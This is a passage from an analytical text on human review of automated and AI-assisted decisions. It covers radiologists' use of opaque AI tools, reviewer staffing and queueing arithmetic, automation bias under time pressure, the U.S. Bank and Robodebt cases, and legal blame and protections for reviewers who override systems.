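A field study can show what people do with an opaque tool over months of ordinary work, which laboratory experiments can't. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. Starting in January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours over ten months watching the radiologists work, and recorded over 1,000 cases. Each department had an AI tool that gave no reasons for its results, and the radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at them. In all three departments, the tool's results differed from the radiologists' judgement in most of the cases observed.

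Only the radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly used their tool's results. The tool circled a suspicious spot on a CT scan, which consists of many thin cross-sections of the body. The radiologists could scroll through the neighbouring sections to see whether the spot was part of a blood vessel, adjust the contrast, and compare the scan with earlier ones. One doctor investigated three spots he had not flagged himself, accepted two and rejected the third.

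The breast radiologists usually dismissed their tool's marks after a brief look. They each read more than 100 cases a day, spending under three minutes on each, and the tool marked many harmless areas. One radiologist said the tool "just points an area out and leaves you to figure it out".

The third department judged children's bone age, which helps doctors decide whether to treat slow growth. Radiologists compared one X-ray of the hand with standard images for ages a year apart, while the tool gave answers such as 11 years 8 months. When they disagreed with the tool, they could only look again at the same X-ray and reference book, and they rarely changed their minds.

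The lung radiologists had no better explanation than the others, but they had far more material to check the result against. This supports giving reviewers access to raw inputs. Lebovitz and colleagues also point to time pressure and to whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty. The three departments differed in all these ways, so we can't tell from the study which mattered most.

Using the AI's results more often doesn't necessarily lead to better diagnoses. Lebovitz and colleagues had no full record of what later happened to patients, so the breast radiologists may have been right to ignore most of the marks. The tools are also several years old, but a newer tool that marks an area without giving reasons would leave a radiologist with the same problem.

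### Why reviewers often see only a score

Research cited by Lebovitz and colleagues distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by the complexity of the model and by the way an organisation works. Some of the opacity at the hospital they studied was avoidable. Published work on the bone-age algorithm showed that it could produce maps of the areas that had most influenced each result, but the hospital's version did not include them. These maps would have answered the radiologists' question about whether the tool relied on the wrist or the fingers, but would not have explained why it gave a particular age.

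Vendor secrecy is a fairly small obstacle in a case like the loan refusal. A software firm may refuse to reveal how its model weighs income, but the lender already has the payslip and usually supplied the income figure itself, so it can show the officer both side by side. Secrecy matters more if the vendor adds data of its own, such as a record of past debts. The lender would then need a contract that lets its officers see those values for each applicant.

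Missing records are harder to fix. Agarwal and colleagues report that the notes radiologists receive from the treating doctor vary widely, and some contain no clinical information. Privacy rules also make it difficult to assemble patient histories for training an AI, which is one reason the chest X-ray model used only images. If the reviewer's file lacks the history too, the reviewer can add little beyond a second look at the same image.

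Test cases with planted errors can reveal gaps in what reviewers can see. If even careful officers can't find an income error using everything on the screen, the lender needs to change the screen before it spends more on training.

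## How much time does a review take, and how many reviewers does that require?

A loan officer who can see an applicant's payslip still needs time to open it and compare it with the income entry. An organisation can work out how many reviewers it needs from the number of cases and the minutes each one takes, plus some spare capacity because work doesn't arrive evenly. If it employs fewer, reviewers have to rush or some cases go unchecked. A large American bank and the Australian government both left cases unchecked and later paid large sums as a result.

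### Calculating the number of reviewers

The *time budget* is the number of minutes of reviewer attention that an organisation provides per case. The staffing formula is:

reviewers needed = (cases × minutes per case) ÷ (productive minutes per reviewer × planned utilisation)

Productive minutes are the minutes left in the working day after breaks, meetings and training. *Planned utilisation* is the share of those minutes that the organisation expects reviewers to spend on cases.

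Suppose a lender has 1,200 credit decisions to review each day, each review takes 6 minutes, and each reviewer has 5.5 productive hours (330 minutes) a day. The reviews take 7,200 minutes in total. At full utilisation, the lender needs 7,200 ÷ 330 = 21.8, so 22 reviewers. At 80% utilisation, it needs 7,200 ÷ 264 = 27.3, so 28. To have 28 reviewers working each day, the lender must employ about 33 people if the office opens 260 days a year and each reviewer works 220 of them.

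A team of 8 has 2,640 productive minutes a day, which allows 2.2 minutes per case with no slack. If a proper review takes six minutes, the team can't properly review most of its cases.

The time needed per case is the hardest figure to get right. Logs of past reviews record the time reviewers took, which may be much less than they needed. The Polish counsellors, for example, rushed their interviews because they were understaffed, so timing them would have underestimated how long an interview should take. It would be better to give experienced reviewers test cases with planted errors and no time limit, and record how long they take to find the errors. The time will vary with the task. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is committing an offence.

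The average also depends on how often the system is wrong, because an override usually takes longer than an acceptance. Suppose accepting an output takes 5 minutes and overriding it, with written reasons, takes 15. If reviewers override 10% of cases, the average is 6 minutes. If a fault in the system raises that to 20%, the average becomes 7 minutes and the daily work grows to 8,400 minutes. A team of 28 could handle this at 91% utilisation. A team of 22 would fall behind by about 160 cases a day while the system was making more errors than usual.

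### Why full utilisation produces backlogs

Twenty-two reviewers have 7,260 minutes for 7,200 minutes of work, but they can still fall behind if cases arrive unevenly, because time spent idle at nine o'clock can't be used for a rush at eleven.

The simplest model of this has one reviewer, with cases that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. Let *u* be the reviewer's utilisation. Over the long run, the number of cases on the desk must rise from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it falls back again, which makes *n* + 1 cases *u* times as likely as *n*. It follows that:

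average number of cases waiting or under review = *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

If a review takes 6 minutes on average, a case takes an average of 6 ÷ (1 − *u*) minutes from arrival to completion.

| Utilisation | Cases waiting or under review | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 95% | 19 | 2 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 10 hours |

Raising utilisation from 80% to 95% gets 19% more work out of the reviewer but makes the queue almost five times as long.

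A team that shares one queue does better, because whoever is free can take the next case. Under the same assumptions, a team of 28 handling the lender's 1,200 cases would have fewer than one case waiting on average. A team of 22 would be busy 99% of the time, and over many weeks its queue would settle at about 115 waiting cases. Real offices differ from the model, since cases may arrive in batches and managers can authorise overtime. Still, an office with a shared queue needs some slack, though less than it would otherwise.

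The model also assumes that every case gets a full review, however many others are waiting. But a reviewer with 19 cases waiting can shorten the queue by spending less time on each, and the quickest way to close a case is to accept the system's output. A backlog can therefore push reviewers to approve doubtful cases without any instruction from a manager. The backlog then shrinks, and the manager may conclude that the team was large enough.

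### Time pressure and AI advice

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, also tested time pressure in their experiment, in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first without AI and then with it. The experts saw a ten-second countdown on half of the 20 images in each round. The researchers judged each estimate by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. They counted automation bias when an expert's estimate was on the correct side without AI but on the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong AI estimate.

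| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Automation bias occurred at a rate of about 7% with or without the countdown. The countdown may have made the resulting errors larger, but each group had only 19 cases, which varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance. There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under the countdown. In a later analysis, Rosbach and colleagues estimated how much weight the experts' final answers gave to the AI's figure and to their own first estimate. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of their own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

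With AI and a countdown, the experts were slightly more accurate on average than they had been alone with unlimited time. An average can hide the harm done by wrong advice, so this result doesn't prove that AI makes it safe to hurry staff. Experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI 67 times, and in 38 of those cases they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one.

Earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which it did and another in which people relied on automation less. In a third, people predicting students' performance found it harder to depart from an AI's suggestion when they were short of time. The results may differ because reading advice also takes time, so people in a hurry may skip advice they have to look for. Reviewers usually have the output on screen already and can accept it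 with a click, so time pressure is more likely to increase their reliance on it.

A countdown also doesn't reproduce a heavy workload well. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, pathologists are usually short of time because they have many specimens to examine, and nobody sets a limit for each one. Pathologists also normally estimate tumour cells with a brief look, so ten seconds is less harsh than it sounds. Months of overwork could have quite different effects, and the best evidence on those comes from organisations that had too few reviewers.

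### How U.S. Bank limited its alerts

American banks must watch for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. At U.S. Bank, software flagged transactions and investigators decided which to report. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how, from at least 2009 until 2014, the bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, which allowed it to employ fewer investigators.

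In effect, the bank used the staffing formula in reverse, starting with the number of investigators and working out how many alerts they could handle. In 2012 it had over $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators. An employee noted that the number of alerts investigators worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". The head of the anti-money-laundering programme had warned in 2009 that staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and expected alerts to rise by 47%.

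The investigators may have had enough time for each alert they received, so a check of their work might have found nothing wrong. The harm came from the alerts they never received, and the bank had a good way to measure it. From 2007, investigators examined samples of transactions that fell just below the cut-off for an alert. In November 2011, staff concluded that half of the transactions sampled over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report, so the cut-off was clearly too high. Some employees wanted to lower it, but in April 2012 the bank ended the testing instead.

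Another rule blocked new alerts for 90 days on any account that had just produced one, however suspicious its later activity. A 2013 review of three kinds of alert found that the rule had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating. Alerts that the software did produce could also go unread. A check in June 2013 found that more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts over wire transfers, and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

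When the bank reviewed part of this period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty, and the total across US authorities was $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). In 2020, FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. His spokesman said he had overseen the programme for only part of his time at the bank and had worked hard to ensure compliance, as Fox Business' *Feds hit ex-U.S. Bancorp exec with $450,000 money-laundering fine* reports.

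FinCEN treated time as part of the bank's legal duty. In its view, a bank that appoints a compliance officer still fails to comply if that person lacks "sufficient authority, resources, or time" to do the job.

### How Robodebt replaced review with volume

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed people from most decisions. For years before that, the welfare department had compared benefit recipients' declared income with tax records and selected the files most likely to involve an overpayment, about 20,000 a year. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, described what changed in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

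Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain any discrepancy themselves, online. If they didn't, the system spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months and was then unemployed for six months would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. The benefits they had properly received while unemployed could then look like an overpayment.

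The department's officers used to review 20,000 files a year. At that rate, the 866,857 reviews the government planned for three financial years would have taken 43 years. In September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

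Budget targets help explain why the department kept going. The government expected the wider package, especially this measure, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The commission found that reducing human involvement was "critical to achieving the predicted savings". Karen Harfield, a senior manager, told the commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the targets required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022).

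The remaining staff may have had quotas as well. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, a compliance officer says that staff had to finalise three reviews a day, which the department denied. Three a day allows nearly two hours for each review, but an employer might need weeks to find payslips from five years earlier. A quota for finished reviews gives staff a reason to close the file before the payslips arrive.

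Even if each officer had completed three reviews a day, the planned reviews would have taken about 1,300 officers a full year. The government expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from those reviews, or more than A$800,000 per officer. If the debts had been that large, it could have afforded to check every case. The commission thought that most of the money was probably in the files officers had already been reviewing each year. Properly checking a sample of the remaining files would probably have revealed this before the scheme began.

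The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The department didn't save the labour it had hoped to, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

More time would have helped reviewers only if they had used it to look for evidence of what people actually earned. The Federal Court declared in a 2019 case that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt, so an officer who carefully checked the averaging would still have approved an unlawful demand. The EDPS blames staff incentives for the lack of checking, while the commission points to an earlier decision to design the process to run without staff wherever possible.

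The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agencies consult frontline staff about new programmes and document the assumptions behind their savings forecasts. If the agencies also had to document how many minutes each case needs, they would be able to see an impossible workload before a programme started. None of the commission's 57 recommendations sets a minimum review time or a limit on caseloads.

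### Choosing what to leave unreviewed

If the lender with 1,200 decisions a day has only eight reviewers and plans for 80% utilisation, it can complete 352 six-minute reviews a day. The other 848 cases must either wait or go ahead unchecked. The usual remedies differ mainly in which cases they leave waiting or unchecked.

| Remedy | Reviewed each day | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of six minutes per case | The 352 cases reviewers reach | 848 cases, which pile up |
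| Cap of 44 cases per reviewer | The 352 cases assigned to reviewers | 848 cases, unless the lender hires more staff |
| More review for riskier cases | The 352 cases that look riskiest | Errors in cases that look safe |
| Random sampling | Any 352 cases | About 71% of errors |
| Slowing the system | All 352 cases it processes | None, but 848 applicants wait |

*A fixed minimum time* is easy to enforce in software, which can disable the approve button until six minutes have passed. But a reviewer can just wait for the button to work, and a simple case will use up minutes that a difficult one needs. *A caseload cap* gives the same average time per case while letting reviewers divide their time as they see fit. It also prevents managers from setting quotas above the cap. The lender still has to decide what happens to cases above the cap. U.S. Bank limited its investigators' caseload and left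 the excess uninvestigated.

*Reviewing riskier cases* lets reviewers see more errors in the same time if the ranking is good. Suppose the system gets 60 of the 1,200 decisions wrong, and 70% of those errors are among the 352 cases that look riskiest. Reviewers would see 42 errors, compared with about 18 in a random sample of the same size. But they would never see an error that the system was confident about, such as the refusal caused by a mistyped income.

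Random sampling shows how often the system is wrong across all cases, but it does little for people outside the sample. The EDPS warns that reviewers usually see sampled decisions only after they have taken effect. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

A mixture is better than either method alone. Each day, the lender could review the 300 riskiest cases and a random 52 of the remaining 900. Over 20 working days, the random sample would include 1,040 cases that looked safe. If 2% of them were wrong, reviewers could find about 20 errors and learn what the ranking was missing. U.S. Bank's checks below the cut-off served much the same purpose until the bank stopped them.

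*Slowing the system* means releasing new cases only when reviewers have time for them. This works well for a temporary surge, but if there are permanently too few reviewers, the wait grows without limit. The delay at least makes understaffing obvious to managers, whereas rushed reviews hide it.

Whether a delay is acceptable depends on whom it harms. A welfare agency that holds back a debt notice gets its money later, but a claimant whose benefit payment is held back may be unable to pay the rent. An organisation could therefore hold decisions that harm the person until someone has reviewed them, and let favourable ones take effect immediately. If about 350 of the lender's 1,200 decisions were refusals, eight reviewers could check every refusal. But wrong approvals would go unchecked, and some would harm borrowers who can't repay.

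### When a longer review is not a better one

With a fixed number of reviewers, spending more time on one case leaves less time for others. Suppose the team of eight has 2,112 minutes a day and the system is wrong in 5% of cases. At six minutes per case, reviewers do as well as the helpful reviewer in the earlier example. The rates for two and twelve minutes are invented for illustration.

| Minutes per case | Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Net errors removed |
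|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (corrects 20%, spoils 1.5%) | 1,056 | 10.6 | 15.0 | −4.5 |
| 6 (corrects 40%, spoils 1%) | 352 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 12 (corrects 45%, spoils 0.9%) | 176 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Quick reviews correct the most errors because they cover the most cases, but here they introduce more errors than they correct. Twelve-minute reviews are the most accurate per case, yet they remove fewer errors overall than six-minute reviews. The best length would change with different rates, so an organisation has to measure how its own reviewers perform at different speeds.

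Extra time also helps little when the reviewer has nothing further to check, as with the unexplained bone-age estimates. That time might be better spent on a second person's judgement, as in breast-screening programmes where two readers examine each mammogram.

Attention can fade however long the review lasts. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when a system rarely makes obvious mistakes. Airport security addresses this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictitious threats to luggage X-rays at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed them. An office that reviews automated decisions could also use planted test cases to set its time budget, by randomly assigning reviewers different amounts of time and finding the point at which extra minutes stop improving their decisions.

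## What happens to reviewers who override?

A reviewer who finds an error still has to decide whether correcting it is worth the personal risk. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a doctor who wrongly rejects a system's advice gets more blame than one who wrongly accepts it. The difference in blame depends on what the system advised, and it may be smaller if the doctor reached a judgement before seeing the advice. Employers can widen the gap by rewarding agreement with the system, or narrow it by protecting reviewers who had good reasons to disagree.

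### The reviewer's incentives

| | The system was right | The system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer follows it | Nothing happens | If anyone finds the error, the reviewer shares the blame with the people who built, bought and approved the system |
| Reviewer overrides it | The error has the reviewer's name on it | The reviewer prevents harm, but often nobody notices |

A wrong override leaves a record. If a loan officer approves an applicant whom the model would have refused and the borrower defaults, the file shows who made the decision, when and why. If the officer follows the model and wrongly refuses an applicant, the mistake usually goes unnoticed because the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Even if the mistake comes to light, the officer can point out that the bank chose the model and told staff to use it.

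Let *q* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong. Let *A* be the personal cost of a wrong acceptance and *O* the personal cost of a wrong override, each reduced to allow for the chance that nobody finds out. If either accepting or overriding must be right, overriding is safer for the reviewer only when:

(1 − *q*) × *O* < *q* × *A*, which means *q* > *O* ÷ (*O* + *A*)

If overriding a correct output is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the reviewer should override whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override is twice as bad, the reviewer needs to be 67% sure that the output is wrong, and if it is five times as bad, 83% sure.

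Suppose an officer is 60% sure that the score is wrong in each of ten cases, and that this confidence is justified. Overriding all ten would, on average, fix six errors and introduce four. But if a wrong override does the officer twice as much harm as a wrong acceptance, those four errors would harm the officer as much as eight wrong acceptances. Accepting all ten scores would produce only six, so an officer who considered only the personal risk would accept every score.

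Most reviewers also care about the people whose cases they review, so the formula shows the direction of the incentive but doesn't predict what everyone will do. A threshold somewhat above 50% can be useful, because overconfident reviewers override too often. But the threshold depends on who gets the blame, regardless of how much harm each error does.

### How mock jurors judge radiologists

In 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist in a hypothetical malpractice case. People considered a radiologist who missed an abnormality more culpable if an AI had detected it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein says missing an abnormality that an AI caught could be worse for the radiologist than missing it without any AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated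 clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it.

This is fairly direct evidence that reviewers are judged more harshly for a wrong override than for a wrong acceptance. The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, since the AI's finding shows that the bleed was visible and that the radiologist was warned. But jurors hear only about the case that went wrong. If the AI also flags hundreds of healthy scans, its warning means much less, and a radiologist may have good reason to dismiss most of its warnings. Penn State reports that jurors were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates, so a hospital that measures those rates can help its radiologists defend themselves.

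The team's follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the order of work matters. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

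Participants were more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available (74.7%), than when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it (52.9%). The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions.

Recording a judgement first, which made doctors less deferential in the skin-disease experiment, may therefore also protect them if they disagree with the AI. But more than half the participants in the juror experiment still sided against the radiologist who read twice. The experiment can't show whether jurors valued the second reading or the independence of the first. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

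Hospitals can add to the risk by keeping the AI's findings permanently on the patient's images. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some do, and that a patient's lawyer could later show a jury the mark that the radiologist dismissed. It also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

### When following the system protects a doctor

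Following AI advice gives doctors the most protection when the advice matches normal practice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked American adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

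In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with members of the public in the United States and Germany. They also included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts often leave the decision to a jury. The table shows how much higher participants rated accepting the advice than rejecting it.

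| Who judged | Standard advice | Non-standard advice |
|---|---|---|
| American public, 2020 | 1.90 | 0.54 |
| American public, 2023 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| German public, 2023 | 0.51 | −0.14 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

All four groups judged accepting standard advice more reasonable than rejecting it. When the advice was non-standard, only the 2020 group reliably preferred acceptance. A doctor who doubts a non-standard recommendation therefore gains little legal protection by following it rather than rejecting it.

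The figures for standard advice combine two reasons for blame, because a doctor who rejects standard advice departs from both the AI and normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two reasons. In the 2023 American survey, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. For the larger dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. With either dose, doctors scored 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it, compared with 1.22 points higher in 2020.

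That drop may reflect changing attitudes to AI, but the researchers also recruited participants differently and excluded many of them in both years. Even the lowest-rated decision in 2023 scored above the scale's midpoint. Rejecting AI advice therefore makes a doctor look somewhat less reasonable, but it does not automatically lead to a finding of negligence.

These experiments also begin after the harm has happened. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on the chance of harm as well as the chance of blame. A doctor who is confident that the advice would injure the patient may be safer rejecting it, because a patient who recovers has little reason to sue.

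Outside medicine, following an AI seems to be a fairly weak excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged decision-makers who had followed advice to act unselfishly. They held the decision-maker more responsible than the adviser, and slightly more so when the adviser was an AI. The average score was 35.0 for AI advice and 37.5 for human advice, where 50 meant an equal split and lower scores put more responsibility on the decision-maker.

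### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a reviewer who had little control over what went wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When this happens, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

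One of Elish's examples is a wrong override. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut the pumps off. More than a third of the uranium core melted, and newspapers blamed human error.

The operators had made the accident much worse, and their decision was the easiest part of the story to see and report. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level they needed to know, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

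Failing to intervene can have the same result. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was off. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

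The Uber case is an exception to the pattern in the incentive table, because the driver took most of the blame for a wrong acceptance. The driver's whole job was to catch the automated system's failures, and video showed the driver not doing it. An office worker who approves one wrong score among thousands is much harder to single out, unless the organisation can produce that worker's signature.

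Official rules can also shift blame to the operator. Elish notes that under American rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If a crash results from how pilots and automation interact, as with Air France Flight 447, only the pilots can officially have failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a well-publicised accident. Employers could reduce the risk by investigating the system before they name or suspend a reviewer.

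Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea about how the public perceives blame, so they can't be used to measure how often operators are blamed unfairly. They still show why the person who made the last decision is a poor starting point for an investigation.

### What hiring and lending professionals did

Reviewers may also go along with a system because they share their employer's priorities, even if they don't fear punishment. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the European Commission Joint Research Centre study that the EDPS cites, examined both the behaviour and attitudes of hiring and lending professionals. The applicants in the study were 528 people in Italy and Germany who had first added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay.

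Next, 1,411 professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Hiring professionals earned more if the person they chose had added up more numbers correctly, and lenders earned whatever their borrower repaid.

| Group | Professionals | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | None |
| Fair AI | 474 | Ignored gender and nationality |
| Generic AI | 477 | Used both, and favoured men and Germans |

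Professionals chose the applicant the AI most strongly recommended only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, although the researchers had told them which they were using. Without AI, their choices favoured women and Germans. The generic AI shifted choices against women and Italians, while the fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

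The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that most participants would have earned significantly more if they had always followed either AI's advice. Participants who received AI advice earned no more than those who didn't.

The professionals in the experiment overrode the AI freely, whereas the Polish counsellors changed about one profile in 170. The professionals had no manager to answer to and did not have to write down their reasons. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, and the professionals had a few euros at stake rather than a career. Still, the result fits the view that workplace pressure, more than a general deference to machines, kept the Polish counsellors from overriding.

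The finding that overseers put their employer's interests before fairness comes from interviews and workshops with only 13 volunteers, not from the choices of all 1,411 professionals. One of the 13 said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, and participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

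A study of thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but it points to a problem that job protection would not solve. Reviewers who agree with their employer's priorities don't want to override, so they have nothing to fear. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people who follow a biased algorithm don't necessarily feel guilty, because they hold whoever told them to use it responsible. An employer that wants fair decisions therefore has to tell reviewers that fairness is part of the job and check the results.

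### Targets, paperwork and sign-off

Some employers pressure reviewers to agree with the system, most bluntly by setting a target for agreement. Every override then counts against the reviewer, including the correct ones. Suppose a system errs in 5% of cases and the employer expects reviewers to accept 99% of its outputs. In 1,000 cases, a reviewer can override only 10 times without missing the target. Even if all 10 overrides are correct, they fix only 10 of the 50 errors.

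A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, disciplined employees who departed from the predictions of a tool that estimates how long patients need care. It also alleges that the company used the tool to cut off payments to elderly people. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed.

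*Extra paperwork* is a less obvious deterrent. In the formula, if each override takes effort worth *w* to the reviewer, the threshold rises to (*O* + *w*) ÷ (*O* + *A*). With *O* at 20, *A* at 10 and *w* at 2, the reviewer has to be 73% sure instead of 67%. The effect is stronger if the employer also counts finished cases. With the earlier figures of 5 minutes for an acceptance and 15 for an override, the reviewer could accept two more cases in the extra time each override takes. An employer can still require written reasons and remove most of this penalty by giving reviewers credit for the extra ten minutes.

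*Required sign-off* can help or harm, depending on who signs. If a manager must approve each override, the reviewer shares the responsibility, and the manager may catch a poor decision. But a manager with a savings target has a reason to refuse, and managers in some Polish offices discouraged overrides altogether. A colleague with no stake in the outcome would be a better choice.

Asking reviewers to sign the outputs they accept, as well as those they override, gives them a reason to check what they accept. This is fair only if they have time to check. A signature from someone with 20 seconds per case adds almost nothing to the quality of the decision, but it gives the organisation someone to blame. Pay can create similar pressure without a written rule, as some bonus schemes for loan officers do.

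### Ways to protect reviewers

| Protection | What it does for the reviewer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation | Makes it unlawful to punish an override | The reviewer may struggle to prove why the employer acted |
| Protection for reasoned overrides | Shields decisions that had good reasons at the time | Someone has to write and judge the reasons |
| Equal scrutiny of acceptances | Makes wrong acceptances visible too | Checking them takes time |
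| Independent reporting line | Lets someone without a sales or savings target assess the reviewer | That person may know less about the work |
| Right to override in a contract or law | Stops the employer from withdrawing the power | The right may be hard to use under a heavy workload |

A ban on retaliation, like the one in the EU's Platform Work Directive, works best against open punishment, such as dismissal the day after an override. It is much weaker against a poor performance review six months later, and it doesn't protect reviewers from lawsuits by patients or customers.

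*Protection for reasoned overrides* is narrower but easier to apply, because the written reason shows what the reviewer knew at the time. A short note such as "the payslip shows €3,900, not €1,900" should be enough. If the employer demands a full report, the paperwork will again discourage overrides.

*Equal scrutiny* does the most to correct the imbalance in the incentive table. The helpful reviewer in the earlier example cuts a system's errors from 50 to about 40 per 1,000 cases. An auditor who checks only overrides will find that about a third of this reviewer's overrides were wrong, but will find no mistakes by a colleague who accepts everything and leaves all 50 errors in place.

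Checking a random sample of all their decisions would remove this distortion. In 100 files from each, an auditor would expect to find about four errors by the helpful reviewer and five by the colleague, a difference too small to rank them reliably. To do that, the auditor would need far larger samples, or test cases with planted errors.

*Independent reporting lines* address the motives of the people who judge reviewers. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, identifies two main threats to oversight, lack of competence and bad incentives. Auditors who depend on a company for repeat business may go easy on it, so Laux suggests rotating them, but recognises that rotation can leave them with less experience. Inside a company, an overseer could report to the risk department instead of the team whose profits depend on quick decisions.

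Laux also recommends collective decisions, reasoning that a group is harder to corrupt than one person. A joint override also benefits the reviewer because no single name is attached to it. But people may check less carefully when they share responsibility, so each member should record a view before hearing the others.

A *contractual or legal right to override* means that local managers no longer decide whether reviewers may override. A union can negotiate this right for clinicians, with a grievance procedure if the hospital ignores it. Legislators can instead impose a duty. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires an insurer's medical director to personally review any denial based on medical necessity and to exercise independent medical judgement. This duty gives the doctor something to cite when a manager wants faster denials, but the doctor still needs protection from dismissal and enough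 time to read the file.

### Does protection weaken accountability?

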